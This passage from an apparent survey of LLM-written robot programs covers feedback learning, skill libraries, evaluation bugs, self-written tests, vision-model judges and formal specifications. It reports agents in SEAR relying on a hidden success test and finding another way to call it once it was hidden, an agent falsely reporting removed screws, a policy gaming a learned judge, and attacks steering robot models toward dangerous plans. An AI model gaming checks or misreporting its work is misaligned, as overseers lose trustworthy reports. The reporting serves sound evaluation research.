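Another approach is to change the model itself. For *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) collected lessons from 35 people who weren't engineers or researchers. Each person taught a simulated robot one task at a time by typing instructions and up to seven rounds of feedback. Google's PaLM 2 wrote reward code after each message, and a motion optimizer immediately turned the code into movement, as in Language to Rewards. The person decided whether the lesson had succeeded.

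The researchers then trained PaLM 2 further on 299 successful lessons, after adding reworded copies of the instructions. One version learned to write the final, successful code straight away. The other learned to continue the whole conversation, including what the person would probably say next. Before each reply, this second version generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and sends only its first piece of code. The method is named after model predictive control, the technique that the motion optimizer uses to replan after every action.

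The 78 tasks covered five kinds of robot, and the researchers kept 27 of the tasks out of training. The table gives results on those 27 tasks as percentages. The retrieval version is the untrained model with similar past lessons added to its prompt. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many of the lessons that failed after the first message succeeded later.

| Model | Success overall | Success after the first message | Rescued by later messages |
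|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 27 |
| Retrieval | 51.9 | 27.9 | 33 |
| Trained on final code | 59.4 | 41.7 | 31 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 66.3 | 34.8 | 48 |

Training the model on final code gave the best first attempts, but training it on whole conversations most improved its use of corrections. Successful lessons also became shorter, from 2.4 messages with the original model to 1.9. The people didn't know which model they were teaching, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the difference. On eight tasks with real robots, success rose from 54% to 75%, with four or five trials per task.

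Part of the gain came from imitating lessons by good teachers. During training, the system labelled the ten most successful users "top-user", and afterwards it treated everyone as a top user. In a test with two of the robots, the conversation-trained model did 10.5 points worse on unseen tasks without this step.

The training mostly preserves a general sense of how lessons go, such as how far people want a robot to move when they say "a bit". The model's weights are a poor place to store one household's preference for keeping glasses away from the table's edge, because nobody can look the preference up there or delete it when the household buys a bigger table.

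### Corrections as files

ARCHITECT, a system built by Chen, Jain and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and saves corrections in a skill library that people can read. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for a real robot arm, and a person watches it run and comments in ordinary language. The agent uses a record of the run to find the line that caused the problem, rewrites the program, and saves the lesson as a skill. It loads every saved skill before it writes the next program.

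In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and to release it before finishing but not while it was high enough to fall. The agent turned this into a skill for placing any object on a surface of uncertain height. The skill lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the force reaches 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. It also includes a section on when to use it.

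The person hadn't mentioned other objects, other surfaces or newtons. The model added these details, which people normally leave out, and its choices here were sensible, but they are still guesses. For example, the file recommends slightly more force for soft surfaces, which would suit a cushion better than a cake.

The researchers measured the value of human corrections by allowing up to five practice runs per task, each followed by a correction from an expert or a vision-language model. They then ran the final program ten times. Code as Policies received no corrections. Success rates are in per cent.

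| Task | Code as Policies | Corrections from a model | Corrections from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Block into basket | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Baseball into bucket | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Fold a cloth | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| Move a cloth, then the banana under it | 0 | 0 | 80 |

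The last two columns are the most informative to compare because both versions could revise their programs. The person's corrections made no difference on the two easiest tasks but a large difference on most of the others. People can contribute physical knowledge that isn't in the images, such as the need to close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip.

In a separate study, six people taught the robot to stand a cup on a table and later a pasta box on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library and 0.83 with the skills from the participant's first task. When nobody could correct it, the robot succeeded at the second task for four of the six participants with those skills and for none without them. This is only suggestive evidence of transfer, because a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, and the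 researchers had chosen the two tasks because they had similar difficulties.

The study also showed that better storage can't make up for corrections that were never given. The robot chose its grip partly at random. If a doubtful grip happened to work during the first task, the participant had nothing to correct, so the library contained no advice for when that grip later failed. The robot failed the second task for two of the three people who had given only one correction, and succeeded for all three who had given more.

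### When the evaluation sends the old instruction

Sometimes the whole instruction gets lost. LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark on which Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE, changes the instruction in some of its tasks to see whether a robot follows the new one. Researchers have also used it to test vision-language-action models, neural networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot motions with no program in between. Li and colleagues report that the released evaluation code gave these models the old instruction but scored them on the new goal.

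Suppose the old instruction was to put a bowl on a plate and the new goal was to put it on the stove. A model that followed the old instruction exactly would fail, and so would a model that ignored language and repeated a habit from training. The published success rates, between 0.00 and 0.01, therefore couldn't distinguish the two.

With the matching instruction, one vision-language-action model scored between 11.2% and 60.6% on the benchmark's four suites of tasks. The wrong instruction may not account for the whole difference, because the retest also used a different checkpoint (a saved version of a trained model), which had been trained on all four suites. Running a single checkpoint with both the old and the new instructions would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the checkpoint.

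The error also affects comparisons between programs and neural networks. Li and colleagues note that, on benchmarks with altered tasks, reported success rates are much higher for coding agents than for networks trained on demonstrations. Where the network received the old instruction and the agent received the new one, the gap is partly due to that difference in instructions.

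## Checking that a program does what was asked

LIBERO-PRO's evaluation code gave some models an outdated instruction and still ran without an error. A robot program can fail just as quietly. It may run to the end and put the moka pot on the wrong burner, or leave it tilted on the edge of the right one. Checks on a program fall into roughly four levels:

1. The program parses, so Python accepts its text as code.
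2. It runs, so it reaches its last line without an error.
3. It passes a formal check, meaning that other software has proved that it meets a written requirement, such as keeping the gripper above the counter.
4. It produces the intended result. The pot stands upright on the burner that the person had in mind.

The person asked only for the last of these, but the first three are much easier to test.

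### How far apart the levels are

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between what was asked and what language models wrote for planning problems. The models translated English descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for specifying a problem's objects, starting state and goal. A conventional planner can then work out the steps.

Suppose block b2 stands on block b3, with b1 alone beside them, and the instruction is to turn each tower upside down. A model might write any of these goals:

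| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| `(and (on b3 b2)` | Doesn't parse, because a parenthesis is missing |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b3))` | Parses, but no sequence of moves can achieve it |
| `(and (on b2 b3))` | Solvable but wrong: the blocks already stand this way, so the planner returns a plan with no steps |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2) (on-table b1))` | Correct |

Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. So almost three-quarters of the files that a planner could solve described a different problem from the one in the text.

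Zuo and colleagues identified the correct files by comparing each one with a reference file. Two files count as equivalent if renaming the objects in one gives the same starting state and the same possible end states as the other. The comparison first fills in facts that a goal leaves implicit. In the last row of the table, for example, b3 must have nothing on top of it, because each of the other two blocks is either on the table or under b3. This method works because the benchmark generates every description together with its reference file, but a person with a new instruction has no such file.

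The 24.8% also understates how well GPT-4o understood the text. Two of the three kinds of problem don't use object types, but the models kept adding them, probably because many PDDL examples in their training text have them. Accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures don't measure what current models can do. The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, reached 34.2%. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but the case study didn't establish how often their meaning was correct.

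Robot programs written by models from 2026 still often run without errors but fail at the task. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a simulated benchmark in which a robot must complete five goals in order. In 65 episodes, the code crashed at some point. In 62 of those, later code ran without an error, but only three episodes completed all five goals. Completing five goals in a row is hard, so many of these failures may not have come from misreading the instruction.

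### Success tests in a simulator

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a success test can be a few lines of code, but those lines can have bugs. Li and colleagues describe a September 2026 audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One test counted a bottle that the robot had knocked off the table as being in the bin, and another accepted a dropped carton. Other bugs affected how the benchmarks loaded instructions or set up the scene. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on part of LIBERO-PRO rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last to first among the methods compared.

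A test without bugs can still require something the instruction didn't state, as when one test required a drawer to open by more than 140 millimetres.

An agent that writes code may also be able to call the test that checks whether its program succeeded. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how coding agents improve with practice on 330 simulated tasks. Programs could call the success test to find out when to stop, while a separate judge did the scoring. On the hardest group of tasks, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs relied on this test, compared with 5% of Claude Opus 5's. In a pilot, the researchers tried to hide the test but blocked only one way of calling it, and both models found another within a single session. A real kitchen has no such function, so a program that depends on one may not stop at the right time there.

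Programs that succeed in simulation don't always succeed on a real robot. Li and colleagues describe ReSkill, a system that rebuilds a real task in simulation and develops its program there. Across eight tasks, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

### When the model writes its own test

New instructions rarely come with a test, so the model often writes one. If the model has misread the instruction, the program and the test can both contain the same mistake. Suppose a person asks for the moka pot to be put "on the stove", meaning on a burner, but the model takes the phrase to include the flat space between the burners. Its program puts the pot there, and passes because the test only checks that the pot is upright and somewhere on the stove's surface. The test can detect mistakes in carrying out the model's interpretation, such as dropping the pot, but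 not a mistake in the interpretation itself.

The share of wrong programs that pass a test depends on how often the test misreads the instruction in the same way as the program. Suppose a model misreads one instruction in five when writing programs. If the test misses 20% of those mistakes, then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all programs are wrong and still pass. If the test usually repeats the program's mistake, and so misses 80% of the wrong programs, the figure is 16%.

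Li and colleagues cite several signs that such tests are unreliable. Tests that a language model generated for industrial control software ran most of the code in simple and moderately complex programs, but often specified the wrong expected results. In a study of a machine that dismantles car batteries, the agent falsely reported success in 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task under one set-up, listing screws as removed that were still in place.

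*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compares programs' checks on themselves with a general-purpose outside monitor. The programs play two old video games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, or adjust an online service's capacity to match demand. The table shows how often an alarm went off, as a percentage. The figures for the programs' own checks come from a smaller set of cases.

| Task | Own checks, program failing | Own checks, program working | Monitor, program failing | Monitor, program working |
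|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 48 | 23 | 97 | 73 |
| Kangaroo | 45 | 8 | 88 | 64 |
| Service capacity | 36 | 13 | 100 | 51 |

The programs' own checks missed more than half of the failures. The monitor caught nearly all of them but also raised false alarms in most of the working cases. For Seaquest, a monitor that the program's author wrote on request did much better than either, raising alarms in 75% of the failing cases and 8% of the working ones. Built-in checks may therefore be weak partly because nobody asked for good ones.

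False alarms can make a robot's failure monitor do more harm than good, because each one triggers an unnecessary restart. Li and colleagues report a study of monitors for vision-language-action models in which this happened once the false alarm rate exceeded 2% to 3%, even for a monitor that caught every failure instantly.

*SEES* (2026) provides some evidence that model-written tests are accurate, based on a comparison with the official tests on 900 runs of simple kitchen tasks. But the model had documentation for the simulator, including a ready-made function for checking whether the robot is grasping an object, and an instruction to grasp one object leaves little to misread. The official tests can also disagree with the instruction, so a model-written test that agrees with them may still be wrong.

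### A detector that learned from sixteen episodes

One case in the study by Wang and colleagues shows the effect of a bad test that goes uncorrected. In this part of the study, Claude Opus 5 practised in simulated scenes without an instruction or an outside judge. It made up its own tasks, wrote its own success tests and saved what it learned for later sessions. It saw the real instructions and wrote its final programs only after practising.

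In the first session of one run, the agent built a detector to decide whether the robot had placed an object successfully. It calibrated the detector on sixteen episodes. Three were failures, and none of those three involved movement, so a detector that counted any movement as success would have classified all sixteen correctly.

Three failures are too few to show that a detector is reliable, because a detector that accepts half of all failures still has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of rejecting all three.

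The detector reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Each report also ended the attempt, so 637 times the robot stopped without trying another grasp. The agent saved the result in its memory as a fact, and that result carried over to every later session.

The final programs from this run succeeded 4.6% of the time. Two other runs with the same set-up but without this detector reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The detector probably caused much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it, because two runs of another model in the same study ended 20.9 points apart despite identical set-ups.

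Wang and colleagues recommend never ending practice based on an agent's own check unless an independent check confirms it. They also recommend recording where each memory came from, so that someone can test it again.

### Vision models as judges

Outside a simulator, a program can't look up where each object is. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a hand-written detector for folded socks that used the shape and area of the sock in the image. It wrongly accepted about 20% of failures and wrongly rejected about 20% of successes.

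Many systems now show a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, most of them with real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognizes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

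A judge with this accuracy can be wrong about most of the runs it accepts. Suppose it correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a new program succeeds in 20 runs out of 100. The judge accepts about 15 of the 20 successes and about 18 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the runs it accepts are failures.

The judges did best when they could see from the video which object had moved. They did worst when success depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. A peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks much like one that is fully inserted. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.773 to 0.797, because it corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

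In this test, every model trained specially to detect failures did worse than all the general-purpose models except the smallest. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports 90% accuracy at spotting behaviour that doesn't match the instruction, on data similar to its training data, but a detector from the same group scored 0.50 on FailBench. *RoboJev* (2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one type of robot arm. Li and colleagues report that on recordings from other laboratories, it was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures than the model it started from.

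Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test the newest frontier models, so 0.77 isn't a current upper limit. Thea, another system that Li and colleagues cover, includes a judge that was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints. All of its errors were false approvals. FailBench's analysis of one model's reasoning suggests that the model similarly tends to treat unclear evidence as success.

False approvals do more damage when a search uses the judge to choose between policies. In CriticHack, a study described by Li and colleagues, researchers trained a policy to score well with a learned judge. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot handled the wrong object rose by 10.9 points. When the judge compared a success with a wrong-object failure, it ranked the success higher only 37% of the time, worse than random guessing. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own success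 test instead, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could have been chance.

An unchanged judge can also miss a larger share of failures as the controller improves. In another study from the same survey, researchers raised a robot controller's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The vision model had accepted 31.1% of the controller's failures before the improvement, and it accepted 50.0% of those that remained. The controller had mostly stopped making mistakes that were easy to see, but it still made others, such as leaving an object hanging above a tray instead of putting it down.

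### Formal specifications

A formal specification states a requirement precisely enough for software to prove that a plan meets it. Lang2LTL, a 2023 system that Li and colleagues describe, translates commands for a mobile robot into linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "at some point" (F) and "always" (G). For example, "go to the kitchen without entering the hallway" becomes

F kitchen ∧ G ¬hallway

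∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the only route to the kitchen runs through the hallway, the planner can establish that no plan will work and stay still.

The developers tested this on a four-legged robot with 52 commands, 12 of which were impossible. Lang2LTL translated all 52 correctly, and its planner stopped at the impossible ones. Code as Policies behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not explicitly identify the impossible ones, but it handled reworded commands better than Lang2LTL did.

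The planner guarantees that the plan satisfies the formula, not that the formula matches the English instruction. If the model turns "go past the sofa" into "go to the sofa", the planner will prove that the robot reaches the sofa. The Planetarium results show how often models from 2024 got this translation wrong.

Some systems check the translation before relying on it. SELP, also in the survey by Li and colleagues, has the model translate an instruction several times and takes a vote, which helps with random slips but not with a misreading that the model makes every time. AutoTAMP has the model compare the planned path with the instruction. On one task with strict geometric requirements, this step and a separate correction of syntax errors raised GPT-4's success rate from 42.7% to 87.7%. The same model translated and checked, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. It probably helps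 that the model checks a concrete path rather than a formula.

People can also write a correct formula for the wrong requirement. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark for checking programs on the small dedicated computers that often run factory equipment. It includes sabotaged programs that never finish. These programs would have met the obvious safety requirement for a valve, presumably because a program that hangs never reaches the forbidden state.

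### People as judges

When people do the checking, the result can depend heavily on the reviewer. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three people reviewed 30 simulated tasks that a language model had generated. The reviewers approved 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks.

Reading the code is harder than watching what it does. A programmer could easily miss the faulty spin penalty in Eureka's sample reward, and someone who can't program would have little chance of noticing it.

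Experienced engineers have trouble too when they can't see the robot move. In a case study from a company that programs industrial robots, four engineers finished 14 of 21 tasks in the time available without a coding agent and 4 of 21 with one. They missed being able to watch the robot move, as they could in their usual simulation tool. The study is weak evidence about current agents in general, because it had only four participants and the agent had to run on the company's own computers. But the engineers' complaint was about checking the code, not writing it. Other systems, such as SHRIMP, let users preview a plan in simulation before the robot carries it out.

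### The regress

Each kind of check raises the question of what checks the check. Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. To establish that a program does what a person asked, a judge has to compare its behaviour with what the person wants.
2. The judge therefore needs a statement of what the person wants, in a form that it can apply. This may be a success test, a formula or a question for a vision model.
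3. The person gave only an instruction in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Somebody has to translate it into that form.
4. This translation can go wrong in the same ways as the program, by misreading the instruction or missing part of the context.
5. So the translation needs a check as well, and the argument starts again at step 1.

If this is right, every chain of checks ends in something that nobody has checked. Eureka's fitness function was such an end point.

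The same problem affects generated software in general. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, notes that human intent is not itself code, although code can make selected aspects of it executable and open to inspection. It lists as open problems whether current tests are adequate and how to check what a program means when running it isn't enough.

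The argument rules out a complete proof that a program does what the person wanted, but it leaves open the possibility of making mistakes rare. Step 4 shows that a check can be wrong, but not that it will be wrong in the same cases as the program. Step 2 is also doubtful when applied to people. Someone can see at once that a pot is on the wrong burner, even if they never said or thought about which burner they wanted.

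### Checks that fail differently

If a program and its check make different mistakes, few errors get past both. On FailBench, an average pair of judges were both wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, so their mistakes differ a good deal. But when Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best judges, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote should have scored roughly 0.82. On assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55.

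All three watched the same videos, so if the camera can't show whether a peg is fully in its hole, adding more vision models won't help much. A force sensor might, because it provides different evidence. Some of the recordings in FailBench include force or sound data, but the judges didn't receive that data.

An agent can also gather better evidence. Li and colleagues describe Fly-by-Code, a system for simulated flying robots in which the agent can write a small diagnostic program when it isn't sure whether an attempt worked. The program moves the camera to a better viewpoint or nudges something to see what happens. False claims of success fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

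*RSIAgent* (2026) describes a verifier that can return "unverified" as well as pass or fail, and that requests more evidence when the result is "unverified". This should reduce the tendency to treat unclear evidence as success. The verifier keeps a separate record of the conversation but runs on the same model as the other agents, so it may still repeat their misreadings.

PyRUA-DataFarm generates simulated demonstrations for training real robots. One agent writes the success test, and the system freezes it before another agent writes the program. The program must then pass the test from new starting positions, and an independent reviewer checks every recording. Li and colleagues report that policies trained on these recordings succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on real robots, compared with 84 for policies trained on human demonstrations. This is good evidence that the recordings were mostly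 sound, but it doesn't show how much separating the roles contributed, because the comparison didn't include a version without that separation.

### Judging examples

People can judge a program's runs more easily than its code, so one could show them some runs instead of writing a specification. This avoids step 2 of the regress, but a few good runs are weak evidence that the rest will be good. A program that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of succeeding 20 times in a row.

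The examples also have to be typical of what the robot will face. Wang and colleagues had agents practise on real robots, with an external evaluator judging each attempt. For four of the five tasks, practice could end early after ten successes in a row, and it did in six runs. The researchers then tested each resulting program on ten scenes an operator had set up. Only one program succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on only four.

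The evaluator may have judged every practice attempt correctly, but the agents reset the scene themselves between attempts and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the block needed a turn of more than 90 degrees in 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice attempts, but in 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. In another task, standing cups upright, Opus 5 knocked one cup off the table in the third hour and made its next 169 attempts, including its ten successes in a row, with the remaining two.

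### Constraints that people write once

Some requirements, such as a speed limit or an area the arm must not enter, stay the same whatever the person asks for. They have to be specified only once, so people can take the time to review them carefully and test them thoroughly. Li and colleagues consider such limits easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction, as long as the robot can measure its own position and speed reliably.

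RoboGuard starts from general safety rules. A trusted language model works out what the rules mean in the robot's current surroundings and writes them as formulas, and conventional software then adjusts any plan that breaks them. When attackers used the strongest known tricks to make the robot's main model produce dangerous plans, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. Part of the process is still translation, because a model has to decide what counts as a dangerous area in a particular room.

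Enforcing limits by blocking unsafe actions can stop the robot from finishing its task. A limit that applies to every instruction also can't specify which burner the person wants this time.

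## Whether the model's world knowledge fills the old gap

FOO and BAR had only the knowledge that people typed in for them. A language model's training text includes cookbooks, card-game manuals and a great deal of robot code, so the model may have knowledge those programs lacked, though how much depends on the kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge of | In Hearts | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The English | What "lead a suit" means | What "put the pot on the stove" means |
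| General facts | Each suit has thirteen cards | Pots have handles for holding |
| The domain | Players often try to empty a suit early | A moka pot has to stand upright to brew |
| This body and this scene | Which cards have gone | How this gripper slips, and where this pot is |
| What this person wants | How much risk to take | Which burner, and how fast |

Training text can cover English, general facts and the domain, but no amount of it can contain the current position of a pot or the wishes of someone who never wrote them down. The system has to measure the pot's position and either ask about the wishes or guess them.

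### The Hearts advice as a program

Mostow's example was the advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. The program below is an invented example of the kind a language model writes for this advice. `voids` holds a set of suits for each opponent, and the comments mark the guesses.

```python
from math import comb

RISK = 0.15                                  # guess

def note_voids(trick, voids):
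    led = trick[0].card.suit
    for play in trick[1:]:
        if play.player in voids and play.card.suit != led:
            voids[play.player].add(led)      # players must follow suit if they can

def chance_of_void(suit, hand, played, voids):
    if any(suit in suits for suits in voids.values()):
        return 1.0
    k = 13 - sum(c.suit == suit for c in hand + played)   # still out
    n = len(hand)                            # cards in each opponent's hand
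    return (3*comb(2*n, k) - 3*comb(n, k) + comb(0, k)) / comb(3*n, k)

def suits_to_lead(hand, played, voids):
    risk = {c.suit: chance_of_void(c.suit, hand, played, voids)
            for c in hand}
    safe = [s for s in risk if risk[s] <= RISK]
    return safe or [min(risk, key=risk.get)] # guess: take the least risky
```

After every trick, `note_voids` records any opponent who failed to follow suit. If nobody has failed to follow diamonds yet, the program estimates the chance that some opponent has none. Suppose the player holds five diamonds and makes the first lead. The three opponents hold the other 39 cards, eight of which are diamonds. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k places out of n, the calculation goes like this:

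- The eight diamonds can occupy C(39, 8) = 61,523,748 different sets of places.
- One particular opponent has no diamonds if all eight are among the other two opponents' 26 cards. That can happen in C(26, 8) = 1,562,275 ways.
- Multiplying by three covers all the opponents, but it counts a deal twice if two opponents have none and the third has all eight. There are 3 × C(13, 8) = 3 × 1,287 such deals, so the program subtracts them once.

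(3 × 1,562,275 − 3 × 1,287) / 61,523,748 ≈ 0.076

The chance is about 7.6%, below the threshold, so the program allows a diamond. With only one or two diamonds out, the same formula gives exactly 1, which is the card-counting rule people use.

The estimate is worse on the second lead. If everyone follows suit on the first trick and the player leads again, with five diamonds still out and twelve cards in each hand, the program returns 33%, but the true chance is about 43%. The formula treats the unseen cards as if they had been reshuffled after the first trick, but an opponent who started with a single diamond has just had to play it, so has none left. Of the 56.8 million ways to give every opponent at least one diamond, 24.7 million give some opponent exactly one. The mistake does no harm here because both figures are above 0.15, but a reader could easily miss it.

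The model supplied a good deal that FOO's programmers had to write by hand, including what a trick is, what it means to fail to follow suit and how to count deals. The threshold is still a guess. A player with seven diamonds faces a 21% chance on the first lead, so a threshold of 0.15 forbids the lead and 0.25 allows it. The right number depends on how badly the player wants to avoid the queen of spades and what else they could lead. The program also ignores that, as regular players know, everyone in the usual game passes three cards to another player before the first trick. Players often do this to get rid of a short suit, so the real chance on the first lead is probably higher than 7.6%.

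### Card games as code

*Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026) gives an idea of how much domain knowledge a strong card program might need. Edelkamp extracted the inference rules from an established program for Skat, a German trick-taking game, and added more from symmetry and from an expert's strategy document, for a total of 139. One is the rule in `note_voids`, and others set bounds on how many cards of a kind a player can hold, such as at least four trumps for a player who has chosen a trump suit. The rules all came from people, with no language model involved. The new version won 85.84% of its games, compared with 84.65% for the original. The gain is small, but the original already had most of the rules, so the comparison doesn't show how far a bare program like the one above would fall short.

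In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can write such code itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a game's rules in English and five recorded games. It wrote Python functions for the legal moves, their effects and the score. For games with hidden information, it also wrote a function that proposes a history consistent with what one player has seen, much as a Hearts player imagines possible hands. Automatic tests compared the code with the recorded games and returned any errors to the model. Conventional search software then used the finished code to choose moves.

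The researchers invented four of the ten games, so those games can't have been in the model's training data. The table gives test results for the five games with hidden information.

| Game | Invented for the test | Game steps predicted correctly (%) | Hidden histories consistent (%) | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8 | 100.0 | 4 |
| Bargaining | No | 98.3 | 100.0 | 23 |
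| Gin rummy | No | 74.6 | 53.8 | 500 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 100.0 | 98.6 | 6 |
| Hand of war | Yes | 98.1 | 93.6 | 144 |

The worst result is for gin rummy, which must appear many times in the training text. (The paper's text gives a slightly better figure, 79%, for its game steps.) Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several interdependent stages. The model evidently had trouble with complicated rules even in a familiar game, though it could code simple rules for unfamiliar ones.

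In nine of the ten games, the generated code combined with search did at least as well as Gemini choosing its own moves. The gin rummy result means little, because Gemini played that game very badly. Most of the strategy came from the search. The model could also write a function that estimated how good a position was, which is closer to strategic advice, but among the hidden-information games this helped only in Bargaining.

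The rules in these tests were complete, but people's instructions often aren't. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left a small board game's tie-break rule out of the rules given to the models. That rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent ones. Models from the GPT-5 family correctly translated the rules they received, but they never inferred the missing one from examples, even when the examples showed it in action. Code without the rule could pass every test on random games and still lose, scoring 0.404 per game compared with about 0.495 for an equally strong player.

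The chance that N random games never trigger such a rule is

(1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

where q is the chance that one game does. With q = 0.025, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. Hearts has something similar in shooting the moon, which random players would hardly ever manage. A model can fill that in from its training text because Hearts is famous. It has no such source for the house rules of one family, or for the order in which one factory wants its machines cleaned. This is a single-author preprint on a few small games, so newer models may do better.

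### What a stronger model adds

Lu and colleagues ran ASPIRE, their system for debugging robot programs, with twelve different models, keeping the functions, practice layouts and test layouts the same. On ten tabletop tasks with the objects moved, GPT-6 Luna succeeded 15% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 56%, and the best open model, Kimi K3, 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both reached about 99%. Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 but cost more, at about $60 per task compared with about $12.

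Success at fitting a nut over a peg rose from 9% with Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5. Earlier agents in CaP-X had failed at this task, and it was unclear whether they lacked a function or something else. The set of functions didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the model.

It is harder to tell which of the model's abilities improved, because a stronger model may have more factual knowledge, better vision and better reasoning, and may debug for longer, all of which affect the score. Two of the tasks offer some evidence. In one, the robot has to get a book under a shelf, but the gap is too low for a hand holding the book upright. In the other, it has to push a plate to the stove, but there is a bowl in front of the plate and a box in the way.

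| Model | Book under the shelf (%) | Plate to the stove (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 | 84 |

Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Opus 5.5 knocked it flat without grasping it and pushed it under. It is common knowledge that a book takes up less height when it lies flat, and Opus 4.6 would surely have said so if asked, but it didn't use that fact at the right moment. FOO had a similar problem, since a definition helped only if something led the program to unfold it.

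### This body and this scene

Some knowledge comes only from looking and trying. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,156 simulated tasks with 47 kinds of robot and let coding agents choose how to control the robots. Their main results come from a core set of hard tasks, which excludes those they judged easy and those GPT-6 Luna had already solved. On 391 of the core tasks, they varied how much access GPT-6 Astra had to the simulator.

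| What the agent could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28 |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45 |
| Sensors, resets and saved states | 53 |
| Sensors, object states, resets and saved states | 68 |
| Full access to the simulator | 77 |

The 28% would be higher on ordinary tasks, because the selection favoured hard ones. The comparison between rows is more useful. With the same general knowledge, the model succeeded more than twice as often when it could look up where everything was and try again. Resets helped more than object states.

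Part of that is due to extra attempts. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues took the tests that the agent had failed with sensors only and counted how many it solved in later runs. One of these runs gave the agent no added help and hid the success signal, so it shows how much a second attempt achieves on its own.

| Where the first attempt failed | Plain second attempt (%) | With exact object states (%) |
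|---|---|---|
| At a step needing precision, such as a tight fit (91 tests) | 19 | 21 |
| At a coarser step, such as putting something in a container (97 tests) | 14 | 34 |

Knowing exactly where objects were helped with containers but hardly at all with tight fits. Resets raised the share of tight fits solved to 36%. This makes sense because seating a part depends on how the gripper, the part and the friction between them behave, which an agent learns by pushing and seeing what happens. In one sensors-only attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis. The guard would fit only within 5 degrees, and pushing harder moved the whole fan.

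The study is limited because it ran entirely in simulation, each agent made only one attempt per test, and other agents labelled the points of failure. A robot in a real kitchen cannot reset its surroundings, so the sensors-only row in the first table is the closest to its situation. Even that row reflects easier conditions than a real robot would face, because the simulation paused while the agent was thinking. Wang and colleagues also ran 54 of the tasks without pauses, and GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17.

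Lu and colleagues watched an agent acquire this kind of knowledge on a real robot. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, had to solve a Rubik's Cube with two soft grippers. It could call ordinary software for the sequence of moves, but it had to find out how to turn one layer without disturbing the others. It wrote down what worked, such as gripping two layers for support. The first attempt ended unsolved after 51 minutes, with three completed turns. The next two succeeded, and the average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3. This was only a demonstration, with three attempts in one session, and a person gave initial guidance and reset the scene.

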